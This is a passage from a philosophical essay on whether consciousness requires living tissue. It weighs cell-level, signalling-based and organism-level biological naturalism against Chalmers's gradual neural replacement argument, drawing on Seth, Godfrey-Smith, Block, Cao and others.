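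In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. (Searle used "biological naturalism" for a somewhat different claim, that conscious states are higher-level features of the brain's biology.) Seth observes that individual neurons, like whole animals, work to stay alive. Each neuron repairs itself and rebuilds its own parts, and some of its firing may protect it from damaging chemicals. He doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what a brain is made of from what it does.

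He also reports a more specific proposal from the biochemist Nick Lane. A bacterium's metabolism maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and this voltage varies with the condition of the cell and its surroundings. Lane suggests that the voltage gives the bacterium a very simple feeling of how things are going. He thinks mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food and descend from bacteria, play a similar role in animals. Their electric fields may influence the firing of neurons, and Lane thinks anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that produce those fields. If he is right, a chip without mitochondria could pass on a neuron's signals without contributing to experience. Researchers can test the claim about anaesthetics, but a positive result would not show whether the fields matter in themselves or only through their effects on signalling.

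Neither Seth nor Godfrey-Smith holds that only cells matter. Godfrey-Smith argues that when cells first joined to form animals, they created a new metabolic unit and with it a new kind of subject. The earliest nervous systems may have served mainly to integrate that unit, by coordinating its movements and timing events such as metamorphosis. He leaves open how an animal's experience is affected by its being made of cells that would each be a minimal subject if they lived freely. The strict cell-level theory, on which experience requires living neurons, therefore goes further than either of them does. It deserves separate consideration because it conflicts with the replacement argument from the first step.

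### Living neural tissue, or its chemistry

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told a newspaper that he believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Ned Block, the philosopher who imagined the nation of China working as a brain, replied on Twitter. Pelczar quotes the reply in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. Block noted that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back again, and added that "we would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant."

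This argument is modest and probably best taken as advice. Nobody knows which features of the brain produce experience, so we should hesitate to discard a feature that every confirmed case shares. Pelczar distinguishes Block from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who thinks biology is necessary because nothing else can perform certain functions. On Pelczar's reading, Block believes that biology contributes something besides function. That makes Block the natural target of the replacement argument, because he has to allow that two brains could share every function and still differ in experience. He may allow exceptions, since Saad lists him among several philosophers who are drawn to biological reductionism but have occasionally conceded that a non-biological system might be conscious.

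Pelczar calls this position "organicism" and defines it as the view that a mind like ours requires a biological organism. Block's remark, however, is about a way of signalling that something not alive could in principle use. A chip in Chalmers's series still exchanges chemicals with its living neighbours, and only the links between chips are purely digital.

If experience depends on electrochemical signalling, it matters where the surgeon puts the chips. Suppose two patients each have half their neurons replaced. In the first, the surgeon scatters the chips among living neurons, so much of the traffic still passes from chip to neuron chemically. In the second, she replaces one whole side of the brain, and most messages between chips are digital. The first patient should then have kept more experience than the second, although both have lost the same number of living cells. If experience depends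 on living neurons instead, the layout gives no reason to expect a difference. The surgeon could also keep every chemical link in place to the end, which would give Robot a brain that signals as Block describes but contains no living cells. A defender of living tissue should deny that this Robot has experience, while a defender of the signalling mechanism should take seriously the possibility that he does.

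### The whole organism

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Seth adopts. The standard example is a cell, which builds its own proteins and membrane. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than itself.

The life-mind continuity thesis builds on this idea. It holds that mind develops out of life and shares its basic pattern. The strongest versions hold that mind is literally life-like. Evan Thompson's book *Mind in Life*, which Godfrey-Smith credits as an influence, belongs to this tradition. On an organism-level theory, experience requires the whole self-producing animal, with its brain as one organ among others.

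Seth tries to explain why self-production should be connected to feeling. He favours the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. In this theory, the brain also makes guesses about the inside of the body, usually to control it. For example, a predicted blood pressure can serve as a target that the body adjusts itself to reach. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas vision presents objects laid out in space. He suspects that beneath both there may be a formless feeling of simply being alive.

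He connects these guesses with self-production through the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how systems stay in existence. A living thing must keep to a small range of states, because there are far more ways of being dead. It cannot directly measure how improbable its situation is, but it can reduce a quantity called variational free energy, *F*, which depends on its sensory signals *s* and its model of their causes, *m*:

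$$F(s) \ge -\ln p(s \mid m)$$

The right-hand side is the surprise of the signals, which is high when they are improbable under the model. Since surprise can never exceed *F*, an organism that keeps *F* low also keeps surprise low. Under certain assumptions, the long-run average of surprise equals the entropy of the signals, which is roughly how widely they spread. With further simplifying assumptions, we can interpret free energy as prediction error. Seth therefore sees one process in everything from the upkeep of a cell to the perception of a face, though he acknowledges that researchers still dispute the principle's larger claims and its relation to autopoiesis.

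This gives a theorist a reason to link the brain's predictions with the body's survival, but it does not show that the predicting organ has to be alive. The inequality places no condition on what the organ is made of. A silicon brain that made the same predictions about the same living body would presumably keep *F* just as low. Seth replies that in organisms the process is continuous and physical, and that algorithms are poor copies of it. Perhaps they are, but that is a reason to doubt that the surgeon could build Robot, and the replacement argument assumes that she has.

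Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a bolder organism-level view, on which a subject must be an embodied, self-producing, metabolizing creature. They start from a form of idealism, the view that experience is fundamental and that a living body is how a subject appears from the outside. They also distinguish felt experience from a more basic "undergoing" of life, which continues in dreamless sleep. A woman who loses a toe under anaesthetic feels nothing, but she has undergone the loss. Bekkers and Ciaunica call a being conscious if it undergoes life in this way. But the replacement argument is about felt experience, which the anaesthetized woman lacks. She is still a living organism, so being one is not enough for felt experience, even if it is necessary.

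### Predictions at 1, 50 and 100 percent

The table shows what the three views predict in six cases, assuming that the chips work as Chalmers describes and that any artificial body sends the brain the same signals as a living one. A prediction is marked "stated" if it follows directly from what a defender of the view has written, "reported" if another author attributes it to a defender, and "inferred" if it is worked out from the theory.

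| Silicon share of brain, and type of body | Neurons must be alive | Signalling must be electrochemical | Organism must be alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, living body | Experience almost unchanged (inferred) | Almost unchanged (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) |
| 50 percent, living body | Reduced or altered (inferred) | Altered in some way (reported) | Unchanged (inferred) |
| 100 percent, living body | None (inferred) | None, unless the chips signal chemically (inferred) | Unchanged, or none if the organism must maintain its own brain (inferred) |
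| 1 percent, artificial body | Almost unchanged (inferred) | Almost unchanged (inferred) | None, unless the living brain counts as an organism (inferred) |
| 50 percent, artificial body | Reduced or altered (inferred) | Altered in some way (inferred) | None, unless the living half of the brain counts as an organism (inferred) |
| 100 percent, artificial body | None (stated) | None (reported) | None (stated) |

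Most of the entries are inferences because defenders of life-based theories have mainly written about machines built from scratch. Seth says that a conscious AI would have to be alive in some relevant sense, and Bekkers and Ciaunica deny that any non-living artefact is a subject, which covers the last row. Pelczar attributes the same view of robots to Block. Seth reports Block's complaint that the thought experiment begs the question, since if experience depends on the brain's material, something would happen to it as the surgeon replaced the neurons. Godfrey-Smith rejects the set-up, but makes a weaker claim than the one in the first column. He argues only that we have no reason to expect an artificial system to have experience relevantly like ours.

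The percentages are also crude because they leave out where the chips go. One percent of the brain is about a billion neurons. If the surgeon spread the chips evenly, a cell-level theorist might expect hardly any change. If the surgeon put them all in the region that handles colour, the same theorist should expect the patient to lose most or all of her experience of colour while still describing the uniforms correctly.

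The fourth row is awkward for organism-level theories. A woman whose limbs, heart, gut and liver are artificial still has 99 percent of her neurons, which are alive and firing as they always did. Few people would believe that she feels nothing. Seth himself calls it conceivable that experience is biological but needs no body, and he suggests cerebral organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, as a test case. An organism-level theorist could say that the organism now consists only of the brain, much as an amputee is a whole organism without her leg. But a brain on its own cannot feed itself or clear its waste. If it still counts as an organism, the theory requires much less self-production than it first seemed to.

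### A living body with a silicon brain

The question is even harder to answer for the organism. Chalmers mentions artificial arms and legs to show that replacing parts of a person isn't mysterious, but pacemakers and artificial hearts make a better comparison because they help keep the patient alive. A pacemaker sends the pulses that the heart's own cells no longer send reliably. An artificial heart pumps all the patient's blood, and if it stops, she dies. Her body did not make either device and cannot repair it. Still, she is a living organism and can feel cold, bored or frightened.

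An organism-level theorist therefore cannot require the organism to produce every part its life depends on. The organism need not even have produced all its living parts, since a transplant patient's body maintains a kidney that grew in someone else.

Once she accepts this, Robot looks like a man with one more prosthesis. His silicon brain keeps him breathing, makes him look for food when his blood sugar falls and controls his movements as he eats. His cuts heal, and he can starve. If the theory requires a living organism with the right kind of perception, action and control, Robot meets every requirement. The simplest version of the theory therefore predicts that he has experience, in agreement with Chalmers.

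The agreement ends when the surgeon starts replacing the body. Suppose she replaces the rest of Robot's body, including his liver, gut and skin, a few cells at a time, with devices that send his brain exactly the signals it received before. When she has finished, nothing in him is alive, and the theory implies that he has no experience. His experience must have faded or stopped at some point, although the chips in his brain have worked the same way throughout. Chalmers's case against fading now applies again, to a version of Joe whose experience of red fades to pink because his liver is being replaced. This seems harder to accept than the original case, in which the replacements were in his brain.

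To avoid that result, the theorist could require the organism itself to maintain the organ in control. She then has to explain why a brain differs from a heart. Her best answer is that the heart only supplies the conditions for experience, while the brain is where the animal senses and regulates itself. Seth writes that living systems have "skin in the game". If a person's brain fails to keep her breathing, its own cells die within minutes, but a battery-powered chip would keep running.

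The surgeon could remove that difference by powering the chips from the sugar in Robot's blood, so that they stop when his body dies. If this would restore experience, experience depends on the power supply, which few life-based theorists would accept. If it would not, the theorist will probably require chips that also repair and rebuild themselves. She is then requiring a brain made of living parts, and her theory makes the same prediction about Robot as the cell-level theory. Organism-level theorists can keep their easy answer to the original replacement series only if they accept that a brain with no living cells can be the organ of experience.

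Pelczar treats the body as the brain's immediate environment. On his view, the living tissue around Robot's silicon brain would matter no more to Robot's experience than the grass around a robot lawnmower matters to the lawnmower's. An organism-level theorist will reject this view, since she thinks the animal is the subject and the brain is one of its organs. The case of Robot does not settle this disagreement.

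### Turnover

Chalmers warns that our qualia might be dancing all the time as molecules in our neurons come and go. His warning applies to every view on which experience depends on more than function. He adds that evolution has favored keeping a neuron's function stable, but not details that don't affect that function. He concludes that function is the only principled place to draw the line.

The objection works against someone who thinks experience depends on the particular molecules in a neuron. Life-based theorists do not have to believe that, because a neuron stays alive partly by replacing its own molecules.

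A frozen brain shows the difference between keeping the same molecules and staying alive. Freezing holds molecules in place far better than life does, but it stops metabolism. If particular molecules mattered, a frozen neuron would be better than a warm one. If life matters, the frozen neuron has lost something essential that the chip never had. This gives the life-based theorist a principled way to distinguish parts that keep rebuilding themselves from parts that do not. Block can answer in much the same way, because a new neurotransmitter molecule carries a signal just as the old one did, and the signalling remains electrochemical throughout.

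Chalmers could reply that metabolism also speeds up and slows down in each neuron, and some neurons die during adult life, yet nobody sees colours flicker as a result. The theorist might say that experience depends on whether cells are alive, not on how fast they use energy, but then she needs a threshold somewhere between living and dead. Or she might say that changes in metabolism affect experience only when they are large enough to affect signalling too. When a person faints because too little blood reaches her brain, she stops experiencing and responding at about the same time, but Chalmers would also predict this. The reply about turnover shows that life-based theories do not imply constantly dancing qualia, but it gives no evidence that life makes a difference when function stays the same.

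### Alive, but not necessarily made of carbon

If what must persist is an activity that matter passes through, there is little reason to insist on carbon. Godfrey-Smith says the particular elements and molecules need not matter, though some may be hard to replace. Seth likewise rejects what he calls carbon chauvinism. He adds that features that seem to belong to living matter itself may turn out, on closer inspection, to be patterns in how smaller parts are organized, and that life would still matter if so.

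A theorist who agrees with this can even accept organizational invariance. She then disagrees with Chalmers about how much detail a description of the system's organization should include. Over the few seconds of his experiment, a part that repairs itself might send the same signals as one that does not. She includes the repairs in the description, while he leaves them out unless they affect what the person is disposed to do.

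Experience could also depend on material without depending on life. Saad imagines that we live in a computer simulation and that experience depends on the silicon of the computer running it. Replacing that silicon might then end experience, but that would not bring any life-based theory closer to the truth.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel separates two kinds of biological naturalism. On the first, computers lack some broad ability that living things have and that experience requires. On the second, a computer might match an animal in every broad respect and still lack experience because its fine-grained processes are wrong. Godfrey-Smith seems to fit the second group better, though Schwitzgebel suggests placing him in the first. Godfrey-Smith grants that an artificial system can really perceive and learn in a coarse-grained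 sense, and he thinks the important differences lie in what happens inside and between cells.

Schwitzgebel argues against the second kind that intelligent creatures have plausibly evolved elsewhere in the universe out of various materials, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only those with our chemistry had experience. This is a good objection to a theorist who requires human neurotransmitters, but it has little force against one who requires only life, since creatures that evolved are presumably alive. Another of his objections does apply to the latter theorist. One would expect experience to play some role in an animal's psychology, but if two systems learn, talk and cooperate equally well, it is hard to see why only one of them should have experience. The replacement series makes this problem worse, because a neuron's self-repair makes no difference to anything the patient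 thinks or does while the surgeon's experiment lasts.

If the surgeon carried out the same series of replacements with living neurons grown in a laboratory, neither a cell-level nor an organism-level theorist would have any reason to expect experience to fade, and neither would Block. She might not even need to make the replacements from nerve cells. Seth describes "anthrobots", small moving bodies that assemble themselves from human windpipe cells, which normally stay put. They suggest that living cells can take on unfamiliar jobs. She could also use artificial cells with an unfamiliar chemistry, as long as they took in fuel, rebuilt themselves and maintained their own membranes. Only someone who required our own kind of signalling would then object.

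Nobody can yet make such parts from scratch. Seth says synthetic biology comes closest, but its engineers have so far modified existing cells. He thinks a robot that maintained its own energy supply and structure would have a real form of self-regulation, but would not produce its own components. The biophysicist Peter Hoffman, whose work Godfrey-Smith draws on, argues that devices of this kind can run entirely by themselves only at the scale of molecules, where random motion drives much of their activity. A self-maintaining replacement for a neuron might therefore have to be full of tiny parts moving randomly in liquid, as a neuron is.

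## The answer that non-living parts cannot do what neurons do

Most life-based theorists grant that the replacement could succeed, so they have to explain what happens to the patient's experience during it. Godfrey-Smith instead objects to line 1. He expects a chip without a metabolism to work differently from a neuron, so that the patient's brain and behaviour gradually change as more neurons are replaced.

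Godfrey-Smith thinks that a mass of internal changes alters her experience, and that the drift in her behaviour is a symptom of them. Hardly anyone believes that behaviour alone settles whether someone has experience, and Chalmers's argument never relied on that. It was powerful because it seemed to hold fixed all the processing behind the behaviour as well. Godfrey-Smith replies that nobody can swap living parts for non-living ones and hold all that processing fixed.

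### How exact a duplicate has to be

Chalmers asks for a description of the brain fine enough to determine what the person is disposed to do, but dispositions can themselves be described more or less finely. Two people may both be disposed to raise an arm when asked, though one starts a few milliseconds later and lifts it a millimetre higher. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that systems are only ever more or less similar in function, so the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no real sense. If a process in the copy takes a millisecond longer, the copy differs from the original, and nobody can say how many such differences a "perfect" copy may have.

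Chalmers has written that a good simulation would include any brain process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith says that an extra millisecond is a difference, though a tiny one, and that if the process underlies an experience, the experience differs slightly too.

This seems right, but it does little to weaken Chalmers's argument. A living brain would fail the same test if compared with itself, since nobody raises an arm in exactly the same way twice. And if a millisecond's difference in processing makes a millisecond's difference in experience, the patient has lost nothing she would miss. The objection works only if the differences are large or affect something on which experience depends. Godfrey-Smith accepts that he needs more, and says that rejecting the usual arguments that material is irrelevant does not show that biological details matter.

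### What neurons do besides firing

The best-known example is nitric oxide, a small molecule that blood vessels and glial cells exchange with neurons. Seth, drawing on the philosopher Rosa Cao, points out that it passes freely through cell membranes, so it isn't confined to the synapses, where a surgeon would probably put a chip's transducers. A chip would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in more places than Seth thinks is feasible.

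The problem presumably gets worse as chips replace more neurons. Neighbouring chips communicate over digital links, with no tissue between them for the molecule to drift through, so someone would have to calculate how it would have spread through the missing tissue and release the right amount at the edge of the patch. Seth adds that dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas of the brain. Godfrey-Smith quotes a passage in which Block mentions transmitters that seep slowly into the fluid around cells, and gap junctions, which are direct openings between neurons that let many kinds of molecules through. Block thought these might be hard or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space, but he set the difficulty aside for the sake of argument.

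Spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, may be just as hard to separate from the upkeep of the cell. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which found that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of reactive oxygen species, chemicals that damage it. The same spike can then both signal to neighbouring neurons and protect the neuron that sends it. Seth concludes that one cannot separate a neuron's spiking from its metabolism.

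That may be true of living neurons, but a chip only has to imitate one. It makes no reactive oxygen species and needs no protection from them. To send the same pulses at the same times, it would have to keep a running estimate of the chemical state the neuron would have been in and fire whenever the neuron would have fired to protect itself. Such a chip would be strange, but the finding does not show that it is impossible to build. Whether it would do what the neuron did depends on whether one counts only its effects on other cells or also what goes on inside it.

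Godfrey-Smith cites two studies for his claim that neurons change with use. In 1994, Jian-young Wu and colleagues repeatedly applied the same sensory stimulus to the sea slug *Aplysia* and compared the responses across trials and animals. In 2010, Asaf Gal and colleagues tracked the excitability of cultured cortical neurons over long periods. Computer engineers, by contrast, build hardware that changes as little as possible with use, except where a programmer wants it to change. An engineer could therefore program a chip to drift, but she would need to know the rule by which each neuron changes as well as how it responds today.

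These three findings are not directly about experience, but a fourth line of evidence is more closely related to it. Brains have signals that cross synapses, and they also have large-scale electrical rhythms, the "brain waves" that electrodes on the scalp pick up. These rhythms depend partly on ion movements too weak to set off a spike, so a chip that copied only a neuron's spikes might not contribute to them. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on the synaptic signals and the rhythms together, and he cites experiments on fruit flies in support.

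In the earlier of these, Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded two rhythms in its brain, one at 20 to 30 cycles a second and one slower. Rewarding the fly affected only the faster rhythm, and only that rhythm fell sharply in a sleep-like state. In 2020 Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates, so the flicker rate that appeared in a fly's brain activity showed which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain, linking the smaller object with reward. Afterwards the flies attended to the smaller object more often, and the fast rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

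These experiments concern attention and sleep, which are related to experience but distinct from it, and nobody knows whether a fly has any experience. The rhythms could also be a by-product of the signalling that produces attention and sleep. Block has also objected to Godfrey-Smith that electric lights constantly expose people to flicker, which should noticeably disturb experience if large-scale rhythms mattered a great deal to it. Godfrey-Smith replied only, "Good question." Still, the experiments are the right kind of evidence for his purpose, because they identify something that a simple chip would leave out and give some reason to think that experience depends on it.

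### Parts that evolved together

Cao's argument, which Seth summarizes, explains why such complications should be typical of brains. Mental functions evolved through changes to existing structures, not from a design that was later matched to materials. Each change came to depend on earlier ones, including some that were arbitrary. William Wimsatt called the result "generative entrenchment", in which a feature that began as an accident can become impossible to remove because so much depends on it. Cao concludes that a replacement part must meet many constraints and that silicon probably cannot meet them.

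The best illustration in Seth's article involves silicon chips rather than neurons. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips for various tasks. Some of the winning configurations exploited where components lay in relation to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried evolving his chips in refrigerators set to different temperatures. If an engineer copied the wiring diagram of one of these chips onto another piece of silicon, the copy might well not work.

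The example supports Cao on how evolution works, but it also shows that a system's function can depend closely on its material even if the system is not alive. It suggests that a part can be very hard to replace but still replaceable. With enough patience, someone could find out what Thompson's chips relied on and provide it by other means. It is less clear whether anyone could do that for a hundred billion neurons.

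Seth draws a related argument from computer science. He calls ordinary digital computation "immortal", a term he takes from Geoffrey Hinton and others, because the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine and outlasts any one of them. This requires constant error correction to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, which uses energy. Seth argues that brains use so little energy that they cannot be computing in this way, and that if they compute at all, their computations are "mortal", inseparable from the tissue that carries them out. This is a good reason to think that brains are unlike laptops, but a weaker reason to think that a chip could not match a neuron, because the surgeon can give the chip more power.

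### How close engineers have come

Engineers have built electronic neurons that match living ones in some respects. In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Kamal Abu-Hassan and colleagues described silicon circuits that imitate neurons from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and neurons that help control breathing. They estimated the properties of the cells' ion channels from recordings of living cells and set up the circuits to match. When they injected a wide range of currents, the circuits responded almost exactly as the living cells did. In 2025, Shuai Fu and colleagues reported an artificial neuron whose pulses come close to a living neuron's in voltage and energy. With sensors attached, its firing can also respond to chemicals.

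These results are evidence against the view that electronics cannot reproduce the electrical behaviour of a neuron, but they do not address most of the functions that Cao and Godfrey-Smith have in mind. Abu-Hassan's group injected current and compared the resulting voltages, so the match does not cover diffusing molecules, exchanges with blood vessels or the slow changes that come with use. The test also covered only single cells, and a device that passes it might still fail in a network where small errors travel from cell to cell.

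Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, distinguishes simulating a brain from duplicating one, and thinks the distinction matters more now that there are neuromorphic computers, whose hardware uses mechanisms inspired by neurons and synapses. The chips in Chalmers's story compute what the neuron would have done, but a neuromorphic part might do something physically similar to what the neuron does. Seth expects that as hardware becomes more brain-like, its functions will depend more on what it is made of. If so, the artificial neurons that most closely match real ones will also be the least like ordinary computer chips.

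### Within the noise

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers answers the objection that no chip will match a neuron exactly. He raised this answer at the 2023 talk, and Godfrey-Smith then reported it from the book. Biological processes are noisy, so a neuron's output can fall anywhere within a range. A chip whose output falls within that range does only what the neuron might have done. Suppose a neuron fires between 9.8 and 10.2 milliseconds after a certain input, depending on how its molecules are jostling. A chip that fires after 10.1 milliseconds is then as accurate as the neuron. Chalmers concludes that, for duplicating cognitive capacities, a close approximation of a neuron is as good as the neuron itself.

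Godfrey-Smith replies that this argument covers only one operation at a time. Neurons change with use, so each response affects later ones, and the differences between a living system and its copy will compound over time. He also counts the noise as part of what a living system does, so he treats it as another functional difference between a brain and a computer, not as a reason to lower the standard for a duplicate.

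He is right that matching single responses is not enough. A chip that fired after exactly 10.1 milliseconds every time would stay within the band on each occasion, but after a thousand pulses its regularity would give it away. A better chip would match the whole pattern of probabilities, including the way it shifts with the neuron's history. If $x_t$ is the input at time $t$ and $y_t$ the output, the chip would have to satisfy

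$$p_{\text{chip}}(y_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) \approx p_{\text{neuron}}(y_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

at every moment, given everything that has come in and gone out so far.

A brain containing such chips would still take a different course from the one it would have taken without them. But the original brain would also have taken a different course if its molecules had jostled differently, so there is no single course that the patient would have followed without the chips. Godfrey-Smith says that the comparison should be between a history in which the surgeon operates and one in which she does not, since time changes a person anyway. In a noisy brain, each option has a range of possible histories, and the two ranges could be nearly the same. Seth grants that digital computers can approximate the probabilities of a random process, though not any particular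 instance of it, but he adds that such approximations will generally be inexact.

How much small errors add up depends on their kind. If a signal passes through a hundred chips in a row and each is a tenth of a millisecond late, it arrives ten milliseconds late. If the errors are random and independent, typically a tenth of a millisecond in either direction, most of them cancel and the total is usually about one millisecond. A consistent bias is much worse than noise, but easier for an engineer to find and correct. Real brains are full of loops, and some may amplify errors that a simple chain would average out. But Chalmers needs the match to last only a few seconds, and Godfrey-Smith's point about accumulation is strongest over the days and years of an actual life.

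Noise may cause a separate problem for the switch in the dancing argument. In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides imagines running a partly random program twice to produce two slightly different videos. Each looks fine alone, but a third video that alternates between their frames may look obviously wrong. A neural circuit and its silicon backup could likewise diverge while both behaved acceptably, so switching rapidly between them would produce a pattern that neither would produce alone, and the patient might notice something. This is a fair point about rapid switching, but the surgeon could flip the switch just once, leaving only one transition to notice. Noticing a flicker in the signals is also different from noticing that an apple has turned from red to blue.

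### A principle with nothing to apply to

Even if Cao and Godfrey-Smith are right that no non-living part can do what a neuron does, that gives no reason to doubt organizational invariance, which says that *if* two systems have the same fine-grained organization, they have the same experiences. But the principle then couldn't be used to show that a brain rebuilt from non-living parts would have experiences, because the rebuilt brain wouldn't have the same fine-grained organization as the original.

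Chalmers's principle applies only to systems that keep the original organization. He relies on this limit to answer the objection that neurons might do something uncomputable, which no digital chip could reproduce. He sees little evidence for that, but says that if it were so, there would be no silicon duplicate, and silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle. He gives the same reply to Searle's suggestion that a patient might slowly become paralysed as silicon replaces her neurons, because such a patient no longer has the original organization.

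This protects the principle by giving up its most interesting use. Someone who thinks the laws of nature rule out all non-living duplicates already agrees that they rule out unconscious ones. She and Chalmers can both accept the principle and still disagree about every robot anybody will ever build.

The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* criticizes Seth for blurring this distinction. Seth presents neural replacement as an argument for what he calls substrate flexibility, the claim that conscious states could occur in some materials other than carbon-based living matter. But Chalmers was arguing for organizational invariance, which leaves open which materials can have the right organization. The points from Cao and Godfrey-Smith therefore count against substrate flexibility but not against Chalmers's conclusion. This is correct, but anyone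 who wants to use the argument against a life-based theory needs the version Seth attacks. Seth also cites Block for the complaint that the argument begs the question, but the post mentions that Block has since changed his mind about it.

Chalmers also answers people who say the operation is impossible by arguing that gradual replacement will surely be possible between *some* pairs of systems. If the objector accepts invariance only for those pairs, her position seems arbitrary, and if she rejects it even for them, she must have some deeper objection. Godfrey-Smith can avoid this choice because, as a kind of functionalist, he can accept invariance for every pair of systems that share their fine-grained functions. He only denies that a brain and a set of chips are such a pair.

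Seth objects to imagining that the surgeon succeeds. He says that if there are good reasons to think the laws of nature forbid something, it is hard to learn much about the actual world by "just imagining" that it happens. This is a reasonable objection to an argument about natural possibility. But his reasons mostly show that a silicon neuron would be extremely difficult to make, and he says only that separating what brains do from what they are is hard and *perhaps* impossible. Imagining impossible things can also be useful. Frictionless surfaces don't exist, but a student who works out how a block would slide on one learns something about ice, because ice comes close. The imaginary duplicate is useful in the same way if a real patient could come close to being one, and if coming close in function means coming close in experience.

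Researchers could make some progress on the first of those conditions. Seth describes recent measures of whether a higher-level description of a system is complete in itself. Let $Y_t$ be the state of a brain described neuron by neuron, and $X_t$ its state described molecule by molecule. The neuron-level description is informationally closed if

$$p(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t, X_t) = p(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t),$$

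so that knowing about the molecules does not help anyone predict what the neurons will do next. Engineers make sure that something like this holds in ordinary computers. In brains it may hold only partly or not at all, and Seth thinks that evolved entanglement makes failure more likely. If it fails badly, a set of chips that copies the neuron-level rules will soon behave differently from the brain, and Chalmers will have to move to a finer grain. If it nearly holds, a near-duplicate begins to look possible. But a positive result would not show that experience depends only on the neuron-level description, because a detail that makes no difference to later firing could still make a difference to experience.

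### Why these functions?

The commentaries on Seth's article raise the question of whether the features found only in living things are necessary for experience, and the same question applies to Cao and Godfrey-Smith. According to the same blog post, Leonard Dung sets out Seth's case as an argument with two premises. Only living systems can have some feature F, and F is necessary for experience, so only living systems can have experience. The evidence about nitric oxide and protective spikes bears on the first premise. Dung finds little support for the second. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, also thinks Seth has not made a conclusive case, and the post quotes his complaint that Seth explains at length how biology differs from computers but not why the difference should matter to consciousness.

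Matthias Michel objects that sponges, bacteria and yeast are all good at minimizing free energy, the quantity Seth uses to connect staying alive with perceiving. People under general anaesthesia still digest, fight infections and breathe. Since so much biological activity is unconscious, Michel sees no reason to link consciousness with self-production in particular. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea ask for a test of whether the features on Seth's list are present only when consciousness is.

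The first premise also has critics. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks most of the properties Seth explores may not be unique to living systems. According to the post, Schwitzgebel's commentary argues that a robot could produce and maintain itself. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what can be conscious.

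Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but rejects the idea that living things act in order to keep their sensory input predictable. A male funnel-web spider can spend years safe in his den, catching passing prey. If he never leaves, he will meet few surprises, but he will never mate. A coral that releases its eggs and sperm at the right moment has acted well, even though it will never detect the result. Godfrey-Smith says that action is for getting things done, whether or not the results are surprising. If he is right, Seth loses his main explanation of why experience should require the functions of living matter, and needs another.

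Godfrey-Smith's own candidate, the combination of synaptic traffic and large-scale rhythms, fits the second premise better, because those rhythms vary with attention, sleep and anaesthesia, but it fits the first worse. In the 2023 talk he says that a conscious artificial system would need hardware more like a brain than present computers have, but that it "might not have to be alive". So even if he is right that ordinary chips cannot do what neurons do, it does not follow that only living things have experience. A life-based theorist needs a function that is closely tied to experience and that only a living thing could perform. So far there is evidence of functions that meet each condition, but of none that clearly meets both.

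Schwitzgebel also objects to the broader kind of biological naturalism, which says that computers lack some broad ability that experience requires. If frogs have experience, this view implies that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog in behaviour and broad function. Schwitzgebel admits that computers cannot do this yet, but he thinks they may eventually, unless someone finds a principled obstacle. Godfrey-Smith can reply that the differences he cites are mostly fine-grained, but he must then explain why they matter so much if a computer seems, from the outside, to match the animal. Schwitzgebel (2026) and his co-author Jeremy Pober argue that experience can arise in a variety of physical media, but they disagree about whether computer chips are among them.

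### The patient who is almost a duplicate

Suppose every chip the surgeon installs is slightly inaccurate. By the end, the patient's brain lacks some of its slow chemistry, its timing is slightly different and its rhythms are weaker. The patient is not a duplicate, so organizational invariance does not apply to her. Arguing that she still has experience requires another principle, that systems very similar in function are also similar in experience.

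Godfrey-Smith does not really dispute that principle. He says that silicon systems are not close enough to human beings for us to learn anything about their experience from it. His remark about the extra millisecond suggests that small differences in function bring small differences in experience. The disagreement is therefore about how much the patient has changed, and in which respects.

If she has changed a great deal, her thinking will have changed too. She may tell the surgeon that the colours look washed out, or grow confused and slow, as people do when they are falling asleep. Chalmers does not object to fading of this kind, and a life-based theorist can say that her experience dims without supposing that anyone is badly mistaken about it.

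If the drift is slight, the theorist is in a harder position. The patient still talks about the game as she always did, sorts orange jerseys from red ones, complains about her headache and judges that the uniforms are bright. The only differences are a few milliseconds in timing. If her experience has faded to almost nothing, she is wrong about it in nearly all the ways that Joe is. Her error is hardly easier to believe just because she isn't an exact duplicate of her former self, so Chalmers could drop the word "duplicate" from his argument and ask the same question about her.

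Godfrey-Smith could answer that a difference too small to disturb the patient's judgements might still make a large difference to her experience. The rhythms might be an example. If a surgeon could weaken them drastically without changing the patient's reports, a theory that ties experience to the rhythms would imply that her experience had faded. But then he would be defending the claim he hoped to avoid by rejecting the set-up, that a thoughtful, attentive person can lose most of her experience and sincerely deny it.

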